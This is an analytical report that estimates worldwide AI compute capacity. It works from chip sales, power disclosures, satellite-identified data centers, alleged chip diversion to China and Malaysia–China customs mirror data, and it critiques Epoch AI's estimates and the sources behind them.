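Several of these estimates rely on the same few analysts. Epoch draws on SemiAnalysis for its H100 and GB200 prices, its Huawei totals, its account of Amazon's production and its check on TSMC's wafers. An error by SemiAnalysis could affect several companies' totals at once, and Epoch's intervals don't clearly allow for that. Most of these analysts don't publish their models, so outsiders can't tell whether two similar estimates were made independently.

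Some figures credited to other sources also repeat Epoch's numbers. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Huawei 132,000 H100e for the last quarter of 2025. Epoch gets exactly the same figure by dividing its annual estimate evenly into four, so the chart can't confirm Epoch's estimate. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports that Stanford's AI Index put world capacity at 17.1 million H100e in early 2026. The index gave the same growth rate as Epoch's January data, 3.3-fold a year, and the same Nvidia share of over 60%, so it probably isn't a separate estimate either.

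### Revisions and the newest totals

Epoch's total has changed several times since the database appeared, and not only because companies sold more chips:

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 8, 2026 | First release, as dated by The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* | More than 15 million H100e |
| January 29, 2026 | Newer TPU models earlier, lower margins for Broadcom | 36% more TPU capacity |
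| January 29, 2026 | Nvidia price bug fixed, price assumptions raised | Almost none |
| March 23, 2026 | Trainium2 cut from 2.5 million to 1.4 million chips | About 0.74 million H100e less |

With the missing figures for the end of 2025 filled in, the total for that date is about 20 million H100e. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The older rate of 3.3-fold a year included the surge of 2023.

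These figures allow two rough estimates of the total for mid-2026. Voronoi's chart adds up to 4.5 million H100e for the last quarter of 2025. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would add about 12.8 million over the next two quarters, bringing the total to nearly 33 million. The second estimate starts from the roughly 12.2 million H100e by mid-2025 in Epoch's January data, after the Trainium2 correction. Multiplying that by the 2.6-fold growth in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives about 32 million. Both estimates use Epoch's data, so their agreement is only a check on the arithmetic. Epoch AI updated its sales database on November 24, 2026, so the database is a better source for a current total.

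## Estimating capacity from power and known sites

Sales estimates give a world total, but they can't show what a particular company is running. Many companies keep their chip counts private but publish their electrical capacity, which an analyst can convert into an estimated chip count in three steps.

1. Settle what the power figure covers. If it is IT power, it needs no adjustment. If it is the whole building's draw, divide it by the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the building's total capacity divided by its IT capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else.
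2. Estimate which chips the company installed, usually from the date and from what it was buying at the time.
3. Divide the IT power by the power each installed chip needs. This includes the chip's share of its server and of other equipment such as networking, for which Epoch adds 14%:

chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × 1.14)

The figures for common chips, with H100e worked out from peak ratings, are:

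| Chip | Server power per chip | IT power per chip | H100e per megawatt of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 813 W | 926 W | 340 |
| H100 or H200 | 1,275 W | 1,454 W | 690 |
| GB200 | 1,833 W | 2,090 W | 1,200 |
| GB300 | 1,944 W | 2,216 W | 1,130 |
| Trainium2 | Not published | About 871 W | 750 |

Suppose a company reports 100 megawatts. If that figure is IT power and the chips are GB200s, the company has about 48,000 GPUs, or 120,000 H100e. If the figure is instead the whole building's draw, with a PUE of 1.4, the total falls to 85,000 H100e. If, in addition, the chips are H100s rather than GB200s, it falls to 49,000.

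Because chips differ, the site with the most power may not have the most computing capacity. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has the most IT power of any known AI data center, at 1,037 megawatts in Epoch AI's late-November figures. But it runs on Trainium2 chips and ranks third in computing capacity, with 818,000 H100e. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has less power, at 946 megawatts, but more computing capacity, at 1.11 million H100e.

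### CoreWeave: power and a chip count

CoreWeave is the best test of this method because it has published both its GPU count and its power use. It told the US Senate that in December 2024 it had more than 250,000 GPUs using 360 megawatts. A year earlier it had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts. In 2024 it therefore added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU.

Epoch AI treats nearly all of these GPUs as H100s and H200s. The result is within 2% of the 1,454 watts that Epoch gets from Nvidia's server specifications, which is good evidence that CoreWeave reports IT power. If it reported the whole building's power draw, the result should have been closer to 2,000 watts.

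Some of this precision is accidental. If CoreWeave rounded its power figures to the nearest 10 megawatts, the true figure could be anywhere from 1,421 to 1,523 watts. The Next Platform's *CoreWeave’s 250,000-Strong GPU Fleet Undercuts The Big Clouds* also reports that the fleet included some GB200s by the end of 2024, while Epoch assumes that CoreWeave deployed none until 2025. This difference has little effect on the estimate. If 10,000 of the new GPUs were GB200s, the rest would average about 1,440 watts.

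For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed only its power, which reached 420, 470, 590 and 850 megawatts at the end of the four quarters. Nvidia's sales had by then shifted to Blackwell chips, which need more power and do much more computation. Epoch AI therefore splits each quarter's new power among chip models according to the mix Nvidia had sold shortly before, and gets about 247,000 new GPUs, equivalent to 508,000 to 556,000 H100s. Dividing the 490 megawatts added that year by the 2024 figure of 1,472 watts per GPU would have given 333,000, overstating the number of new chips by about 35% and understating their computing capacity by about 37%.

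Epoch estimates CoreWeave's fleet at the end of 2025 at 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000. That interval looks too narrow, because Epoch assumes that CoreWeave buys the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China. CoreWeave says in its *2025 Annual Report* that it is consistently first to market with new hardware. If everything it added in 2025 was Blackwell, the additions alone would come to about 590,000 H100e, and the fleet would be well above the top of the interval.

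### How much the revenue check proves

Epoch AI checked its estimate of CoreWeave's GPU fleet against the company's revenue. It assumed that Hopper GPUs rent for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, and that customers pay for 80% of the available hours. On those assumptions, the fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

The match is reassuring about the fleet as a whole but is a weak check on the more uncertain count of chips added in 2025. On these assumptions, the 250,000 GPUs that CoreWeave had already disclosed would earn about $3.5 billion of the $4.93 billion. The newer GPUs account for only about $1.4 billion because many of them came online late in the year. If Epoch's count of them were 20% too high, modeled revenue would change by less than $0.3 billion, while raising utilization from 80% to 90% would change it by twice as much.

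Epoch's second check is weaker still. Epoch multiplied CoreWeave's 850 megawatts by the ratio at OpenAI's Abilene site, which was about 864 H100e per megawatt in March 2026, and got 734,000 H100e, close to 781,000. But Abilene was probably still partly empty, since a site full of Blackwells should give about 1,200 H100e per megawatt. Epoch's late-November figures for Abilene are 824 megawatts and 1.02 million H100e. At that ratio, CoreWeave's fleet would be over a million H100e, so the earlier match was mostly luck.

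CoreWeave has grown quickly since then. CoreWeave (2026) announced in May that its active power had passed 1 GW. It reached 1.5 GW at the end of June, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and more than 1.7 GW at the end of September, as CoreWeave (2026) reported in its third-quarter results. If the 850 megawatts added in those nine months all went to Blackwells, that would be enough power for roughly 380,000 to 410,000 GPUs and would bring the whole fleet to about 1.7 to 1.8 million H100e. This estimate is rough, partly because CoreWeave has begun to install Rubin chips.

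Repeating the revenue check for 2026 would require updated prices. CoreWeave raised prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). Applying the new prices to all of its revenue would cut the implied number of GPUs by 27%, but that cut would be too large, since its average contract lasts about five years and many customers presumably still pay older rates.

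Some "active" power may also be earning no money. The short seller Jim Chanos calculated that CoreWeave's annualized revenue per active megawatt had fallen to $9.2 million, from about $10.3 million a year earlier. The cause could be lower prices in long contracts or new capacity that customers had not yet started paying for.

### OpenAI: two methods that mostly agree

OpenAI has published its power for the ends of 2023 (0.2 GW), 2024 (0.6 GW) and 2025 (1.9 GW), but it has never published a matching chip count. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that these figures refer to IT power.

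OpenAI rents its chips on long contracts, so Epoch assumes that the chips added each year stay in the fleet and that their mix of models resembles Nvidia's sales for that year. It divides each year's added power among the models in proportion to the total power needed by all the units of each model sold that year. For example, if Nvidia had sold a million H100s that each need 1,500 watts and a million A100s that each need 1,000 watts, 60 of every 100 new megawatts would go to H100s and 40 to A100s.

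The chip mix matters a lot for 2025, when OpenAI added 1.3 GW. That much power would run H100s with a total capacity of about 0.9 million H100e, or GB200s with almost 1.6 million H100e. Epoch doesn't know how long OpenAI's suppliers took to install new chips, so it allows for a lag of half a quarter to two quarters. A longer lag means more Hoppers and therefore less computing capacity.

Epoch also made a separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025:

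| End of year | From power (H100e) | 90% interval | From spending (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 384,000 | 276,000–485,000 | 506,000 | 297,000–773,000 |
| 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.64 million | 1.14–2.41 million |

The estimates for 2025 are only 6% apart, which is partly luck, because each interval is about a million H100e wide. Still, the spending estimate helps to clarify what OpenAI's 1.9 GW figure measures. Epoch calculates that if it were the total power draw of the buildings, OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100e, which is below the bottom of the range from spending.

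For 2024, the estimate from spending is almost a third higher than the estimate from power. The power figure is for a single date, but spending covers a whole year, so Epoch has to guess how fast OpenAI was spending on December 31. If spending grew steadily between the two annual totals, the rate on that date was about $10.2 billion a year, which pays for 506,000 H100e at roughly $2.30 per H100e per hour. If most of the growth came later in 2025 and the rate was still $7.7 billion, the same price gives 384,000, about the same as the power estimate. The two estimates would also roughly agree at the $10.2 billion rate if the price were about $3.

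Rounding in the power figure can't explain the difference, since 0.65 GW instead of 0.6 GW would add only 8%. Even if every chip were an H100, 506,000 H100e would need about 0.735 GW, and hardly any of the more efficient Blackwells were running yet to reduce that. For that figure to be right, OpenAI would have to have understated its own power by almost a fifth. This is a good reason to agree with Epoch, which prefers the power estimate.

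### Anthropic: a figure from a rival

The 1.4 GW figure for Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025 comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI had an interest in making its competitor look small and may not have known the real number, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

The conversion is also harder because Anthropic uses Trainium and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's chips. Epoch assumes that Trainium2 used 52% of the power and provided 754 H100e per megawatt, while the rest of the fleet provided 977. The average is about 865, which leads to Epoch's estimate of 1.19 million H100e. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, so most of the uncertainty comes from the memo.

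Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but the memo puts its power at about 74% of OpenAI's. If Anthropic's compute had also been 42% of OpenAI's, it would have had only about 730,000 H100e. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Trainium and TPU chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's.

Amazon's data centers suggest that 730,000 is too low. Epoch estimates that New Carlisle had 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and that a site in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, had another 200,000. If Anthropic used all the capacity at both sites, only 60,000 of the 730,000 would be left for everything it rented from Google and all of its Nvidia chips. That is hard to believe, so the memo's figure seems more plausible than the spending figure, even though the memo comes from a rival.

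Epoch has no power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so it relies on spending alone and estimates 209,000 H100e, with an interval of 145,000 to 298,000. For OpenAI at that date, the estimate from spending was much higher than the one from power, so the Anthropic figure could easily be too high as well.

### Finding and measuring individual sites

The other way to estimate capacity is to list data centers one by one. Epoch AI finds them through company announcements, news, social media and other databases, and sometimes by accident. While looking for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, Epoch's researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they looked like those at Amazon's site in Indiana.

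Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Each source of evidence helps with a different part of the estimate:

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free satellite images | When builders cleared land and put on roofs | Too blurred to show equipment |
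| High-resolution satellite images | Number and type of cooling units | Not every building has visible cooling |
| Air-quality permits | Number and size of backup generators | Plans change, and the largest sites may lack full backup |
| Company documents | Power, number of chips, sometimes the customer | Companies choose what to publish |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also concludes that permits and company publications are not enough without satellite images. But it draws on Epoch's project, so it doesn't independently confirm Epoch's figures.

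Cooling equipment reveals capacity because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. From the specifications of hundreds of products, Epoch worked out how much heat a unit can remove given its type, its size and the number and width of its fans. Then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. A Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide, and Epoch's model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

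For given specifications, the true cooling capacity could be as little as half or as much as double what Epoch's model predicts. Where Epoch had another estimate to compare, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that estimate, but Epoch had tuned the model on the same data. Epoch thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch's model once gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Combining several sources makes such mistakes easier to catch. For Abilene, Epoch had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

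When nobody has disclosed a site's chips, Epoch infers them from what the owner was buying a quarter earlier. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025 uses B200s. A satellite image is therefore much better evidence for a site's power figure than for its H100e figure.

### How much the catalogs cover

An earlier catalog, described by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, lists about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. The researchers ran automated searches for news of large clusters, added entries from existing lists, and compared the results with public estimates of chip production and ownership. They concluded that they had found 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage varied widely:

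| Chips or owner | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 20–37% |
| AMD MI300 | 18% |
| Nvidia A100 | 8–16% |
| Google TPU | Under 4% |
| Nvidia H20 (for China) | 0% |
| Meta's H100s | 43% |
| Microsoft's H100s | 14–25% |
| Google's H100s | 5% |
| ByteDance's Hoppers | 3% |
| Apple's H100s | 0% |

These percentages are rough. Dividing the catalog's 830,000 H100s and H200s by the production estimates the study cites gives 18–33%. For CoreWeave, the study compares 57,000 GPUs in the catalog with 175,000 that the company owned, but reports coverage of 22.8%. The correct figure is 33%; 22.8% is 57,000 divided by CoreWeave's full 250,000. The overall comparison also counts chips rather than H100e. Coverage of computing capacity was probably higher than coverage of chips, because most of the chips in the catalog are H100s and H200s and most of the missing ones are weaker.

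Epoch's newer data-center catalog covers much more. The 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten cite dates from its launch. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It now covers 96 sites, with 15.1 GW of IT power and 46% of the compute. If the missing sites have a similar mix of chips, the world total is about 33 GW. The 90% interval for coverage is 30% to 79%, which puts the total between 19 and 50 GW.

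Coverage seems to be growing more slowly. The catalog has gained ten sites since September, but its coverage has risen only two percentage points, although the world total was also growing. Five sites account for about a quarter of the catalog's power, and the researchers have probably found most others of that size. Each of the smaller sites still missing would add little.

### Why some sites are easier to record

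Large sites attract news coverage, need more permits and are easier to see from above. Their owners may also want publicity. A cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips can win customers by announcing a big cluster, while Google had little to gain from describing the TPUs it used itself. Even companies that publicize their largest systems have no reason to list the smaller ones.

Recent sites are easier to assess partly because newer chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment has to go outside. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch also excluded most data centers that opened before 2024, so its data may miss new chips in older buildings.

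American sites are easier to track where local governments put permits online. In China, announcements often omit the type and number of chips, give one total for several campuses, or count server racks instead of chips. Chinese owners have a reason for secrecy even if none of their chips are smuggled, because past announcements led to US sanctions. Pilz and colleagues did not publish their method for finding Chinese systems because Chinese web pages cited in earlier research had disappeared or been replaced with malware.

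The catalog's overall coverage of China was no worse than elsewhere, however. IDC put China's AI capacity at 725 exaFLOPS in 16-bit operations at the end of 2024, and the catalog included 20% of that. It covered large Chinese companies such as ByteDance poorly, partly because many of its Chinese entries give a system's performance but not its chips. The IDC figure also makes China's official total of 1,590 exaFLOPS a year later easier to interpret. If that total is also in 16-bit operations, capacity grew 2.2-fold in a year, which is quite believable.

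A catalog that covers some countries more fully than others can distort national shares. Suppose the United States has 70% of the world's compute, and a catalog records 60% of American capacity but only 20% of everyone else's. The catalog would then include American compute equal to 42% of the world total and foreign compute equal to 6%, so the American share would appear to be 88%. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the capacity in their catalog and China 15%. They believe this distribution is broadly representative, but they could measure national coverage only for China because they found no reliable total for any other country.

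## Estimating chips diverted from declared buyers

In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte traced a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, found in a Shanghai data center, to a Malaysian customer. Gigabyte had legally delivered the rack about a year earlier, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Nvidia had recorded the sale, so the world total already includes these chips, and only the breakdowns by owner and country are wrong.

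As with rented chips, an analyst who adds chips smuggled after their original sale to China's total must subtract them from someone else's. The correction is a small share of the world total but a larger share of the holdings of the companies it comes from. At the end of 2025, American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's 20 million H100e, and Chinese companies owned just over 5%. That leaves about 4.8 million for everyone else. If 660,000 of those were in China, as Epoch AI estimates, the figure for everyone else is about 16% too high.

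### Two ways to estimate the same chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips reached China in violation of American export controls by the end of 2025. The estimate has two starting points, the chips that allegedly left the legal supply chain and the sellers of such chips in China.

The first side adds up cases from indictments and press investigations, which come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of that:

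| Alleged case | Chips | H100e | Share that Epoch's model assumes reached China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of Supermicro, an American server maker | About 80,000 | 141,000 | Half to all |
| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | 50,000 | 111,000 | None to all |
| Ten smaller cases | About 27,000 | 30,000 | Varies by case |

Most of these allegations have not been proved in court. The Supermicro indictment describes $2.5 billion of servers, but explicitly claims that only $510 million worth reached China. Epoch AI therefore discounts the total, then scales it up for cases nobody has discovered:

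smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that is real and reached China ÷ detection rate

The second side multiplies the number of sellers by their sales:

smuggled chips = sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that go through sellers

Epoch estimates that 38 to 150 sellers each handled 204 to 12,000 chips in 2024. Multiplying the low ends of these ranges gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale, about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips each, give 117,000 chips. Epoch assumes that 82% of smuggled chips go through such sellers, which raises the midpoint total to 143,000.

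The evidence on sellers is limited. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 sellers in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 and spoke to 11. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate their stock, and different sellers may be offering the same chips.

| Method | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged diversions | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Sellers in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
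| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The combined median is closer to the sellers' figure, although Epoch gave more weight to the diversions. This happens because the method averages random draws from two lopsided distributions. Suppose each method gives 0.3, 0.5 or 2 million with equal probability. Each has a median of 0.5 million, but the average of one draw from each has a median of 1.15 million, because a single high draw pulls the average up.

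Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. Both methods use five of the same cases, and Epoch AI can't tell how much the $1 billion of sales that the Financial Times reported in mid-2025 overlaps with the Supermicro case. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than either method's own, so it is probably too high.

### How much depends on the detection rate

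Epoch AI's median detection rate is about 25%. Its main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, but a note to the same report puts the top at 60%. Without the other adjustments, dividing the 282,000 H100e of alleged diversions by each rate gives:

| Share of smuggled compute detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.82 million |
| 25% | 1.13 million |
| 60% | 470,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 |

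The highest total is eight times the lowest and equals ChinaTalk's estimate for all the compute available to China, including rented chips. A rate as low as 10% is therefore hard to believe unless many of the allegations are false.

The 25% row is about twice Epoch's median of 530,000 for this method because Epoch discounts the allegations first. Using the middle of the range for each of the two big cases leaves about 191,000 H100e. Epoch's median for the accuracy of reporting is 80%, which reduces that to 153,000, and dividing by 25% gives about 610,000. The remaining difference is probably due to how the model combines its ranges.

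Epoch AI chose the 25% by analogy with other crimes. It says it was influenced by detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and it considers financial fraud a better comparison than drug smuggling. Its best argument is that catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier deals, so diverted chips can be detected far more often than they are intercepted. The Supermicro case alone is a hundred times larger than Malaysian customs officers' seizures from one network, which total just over $25 million of chips in at least five cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*.

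But the comparison with tax has a weakness, because nobody can inspect a random sample of Chinese data centers the way a tax authority can audit a random sample of returns to estimate how much evasion it normally misses.

The size of smuggling networks also matters. Suppose two networks smuggle 100,000 chips each and 100 others smuggle 1,000 each. Investigators who find both large networks and ten small ones have found 12% of the networks but 70% of the chips. Epoch needs the percentage of chips found, and a rate based on the number of offenders could be much too low. However, the large cases may dominate Epoch's list only because journalists and prosecutors pursue them.

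The rate also rises with time, since investigations can take years. Epoch made its estimate in April 2026, only four months after the period it covers. In November, Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* described a new investigation by The Information. The Information alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move about 240,000 H100s, H200s and A100s, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify this.

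The price of about $31,000 per chip is plausible. But Megaspeed imported only $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that studies trade and ownership records. So at least $2.9 billion worth of the chips would have had to come through other companies.

The new allegation may overlap with Epoch's Megaspeed entry, though Epoch took those chips to be mostly Blackwells. Counting all 240,000 chips as H100s, which is slightly too generous, gives these results:

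| Treatment of the new allegation | Alleged total (H100e) | Implied total at 25% detection | Detection rate if 660,000 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 282,000 | 1.13 million | 43% |
| Replaces the Megaspeed entry | 411,000 | 1.64 million | 62% |
| Added to the list | 522,000 | 2.09 million | 79% |

Epoch's 25% detection rate was a guess about how much smuggling investigators had found by April, and they have found more since. If the new allegation is true, both the total and the detection rate probably need to go up, though some of the chips may have moved in 2026, after Epoch's cutoff. Keeping the rate at 25% would therefore be a mistake, as it would double Epoch's estimate of smuggling. A separate American indictment in October, over more than $300 million of servers, would change the estimate much less, adding about 17,000 H100e at the Supermicro case's ratio of compute to dollars.

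### Three estimates that share their evidence

Two earlier estimates are lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. ChinaTalk then took the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own for 2025.

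| Median estimate | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 140,000 | Same as CNAS | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | None | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000, by Epoch's comparison | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | None | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | None | 452,000 | 660,000 |

(Epoch's two years don't add up to its total because medians generally don't add.)

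Much of the disagreement between Epoch and ChinaTalk is about which chips were smuggled. Epoch's estimate for 2025 is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 54% higher in H100 equivalents (H100e), because Epoch thinks about half the chips were Blackwells. With Epoch's mix, ChinaTalk's 216,000 chips would equal about 370,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk also counted each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100e, although about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were the weaker A100s. Using 103,000 H100e for that year would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

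All three estimates depend on the model CNAS built for 2024 and on the press investigations behind it. ChinaTalk uses the model's result directly, while Epoch uses CNAS's ranges for the number of sellers and their sales. If actual sales per seller were half what CNAS assumed, Epoch's seller-based estimate would fall by about half, and ChinaTalk's estimate for 2024 would probably fall too. Epoch and ChinaTalk also rely on the Financial Times report and the Supermicro case. The Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

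CNAS researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They called these data patchy and probably unreliable. The figure is close to a Chinese startup founder's guess that the country had more than 100,000 H100s that year, but neither figure came from counting chips.

Epoch's list of diversions is the most independent evidence in the three estimates, because prosecutors can obtain documents that journalists can't. The list leaves out chips whose diversion went undetected, so it can't confirm the total.

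### China's and Malaysia's records of the same trade

Customs data provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone discovering a case of diversion. The exporting and importing countries should both record a shipment, so comparing their records, known as mirror trade data, can reveal goods that only one side recorded.

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares the two countries' trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The direction of the gap is consistent with smuggling, because selling American-restricted chips is legal within China, which gives importers there less reason to hide them than exporters in Malaysia.

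The missing $3.2 billion would pay for about 94,000 H100e if spent on H100s at $34,000 each, or about 160,000 if spent on Blackwells at $50,000 each, with both prices including the rest of the server. Those chips would be part of the 660,000, so they shouldn't be added to it. The number would be lower if China's records show black-market prices, which can be up to twice the manufacturer's.

Records of lawful trade also disagree, for several reasons:

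| Possible explanation | How much of the $3.2 billion it could explain | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | About $0.3 billion, for a two-month delay | Comparing a longer period |
| Freight and insurance | About $0.06 billion, at 10% | Comparing weights or numbers of servers |
| Country-of-origin rules | Possibly all | Malaysia's exports to Singapore and Hong Kong |
| Transshipment | Possibly all | Malaysian transit permits |
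| Different customs codes | Possibly most | Adding related codes together |

Neither timing nor valuation can plausibly explain the whole gap. China recorded an average of about $158 million a month, so goods would have had to spend 20 months in transit to account for it. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values don't, but those costs would have to be more than five times the value of the servers to explain the gap.

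Country-of-origin rules are harder to dismiss. Under international guidelines, countries should record imports by where the goods were made and exports by their last known destination. If a Malaysian factory sold servers to a dealer in Singapore who resold them to China, China would record an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia would record an export to Singapore, even though nobody hid anything.

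The same rules create a problem for the smuggling explanation. A server assembled in Taiwan is still of Taiwanese origin after passing through Malaysia, so a Chinese importer who declared its origin correctly would report an import from Taiwan. Such servers could be part of the $3.8 billion only if importers wrongly declared Malaysia as the origin, or if China's figures list imports by the country they were shipped from, not the country of origin.

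Legal and illegal transshipment could both produce a gap, because countries often leave goods in transit out of their trade statistics. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that the 30 servers Malaysian officers seized in October 2026 were in an airport free trade zone, on their way from one Asian country to another. Ordinary servers can take the same route legally. But since 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for the transit of high-performance American AI chips, so officials could compare China's records with the permits. Any AI servers among the unmatched shipments would be hard to explain as legal trade.

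### How far customs codes can differ

Trade between Taiwan and the United States shows how large an innocent gap can be. de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a note by Federal Reserve staff, track AI hardware with three customs codes. Most countries share these codes only to six digits, and officials in two countries may put the same product under different ones. Adding up the monthly data in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026) gives these totals for 2024:

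| Code | Example | US imports from Taiwan, $ billion | Taiwan's exports to the US, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Complete servers | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| 8471.80 | Boards that hold several GPUs | 6.7 | 31.8 |
| 8473.30 | Graphics cards and other parts | 25.0 | 6.8 |
| Total | | 47.6 | 54.5 |

Taiwan's figure for code 8471.80 is almost five times the American one, while the American figure for 8473.30 is almost four times Taiwan's. The combined totals for all three codes differ by only about 15%, so most of the disagreement seems to come from the two sides coding the same goods differently.

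The two countries' figures for a code can also match in one year and differ in the next. Their figures for complete servers were almost identical in 2024, but in July 2025 the United States recorded $8.9 billion and Taiwan $3.9 billion. Anyone checking only that code would have found $5 billion of apparently missing exports that month, more than the gap between Malaysia and China over two years. With all three codes included, the two totals for that month were within 3% of each other.

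China's figure for servers from Malaysia is more than six times Malaysia's own. This gap is much larger than the 15% difference between the American and Taiwanese totals, but not much larger than the differences between their figures for individual codes. If the gap remains after adding up all three codes on both sides, classification is a poor explanation for it, but if most of the gap disappears, most of the evidence for smuggling does too.

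The gap is a reason to investigate, but not yet an estimate of smuggled chips. Diversion probably explains some of it, given the Shanghai rack and the Malaysian seizures. A small gap wouldn't have ruled out smuggling, since both countries can miss the same shipment. Officials said the shipper of the 30 seized servers had declared them as other goods, so no total for servers would have included them.

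### What the codes can and cannot isolate

None of the three codes covers only AI chips. Code 8471.50 includes servers for websites and bank records, and 8473.30 includes gaming cards and ordinary computer parts. Trade under the three codes came to more than $272 billion in the first half of 2025, while Nvidia's data-center business earned $194 billion in all of fiscal 2026. The trade total includes non-AI goods and counts some hardware twice, for example when parts go from Taiwan to Mexico and then enter the United States inside a finished server.

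The trade code for processors, 8542.31, misses most GPUs and mixes AI chips with non-AI chips. Even the more detailed American code for GPUs shows far fewer imports than TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest. de Soyres and colleagues think this is because GPUs usually cross the border inside cards or servers. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes the same point about chips in general. About 10% of the world's chip production enters the United States inside phones, computers and other goods, where trade data don't count it as chips.

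The three codes covered about 2% of world merchandise trade in 2025, while the World Trade Organization's broader list of roughly 100 AI-related products covers about 15%. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) used a language model to sort the more detailed ten-digit American codes and found that AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025. That category includes products used to build and operate AI infrastructure, so its share of imports is a poor guide to the number of chips.

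Customs data are better at showing sudden changes. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. But Malaysia was building data centers, and buyers were hurrying to beat a planned American export rule. That month's exports equaled more than half of the two-year gap, so even if all of the missing servers were smuggled AI servers, many others probably stayed in Malaysia.

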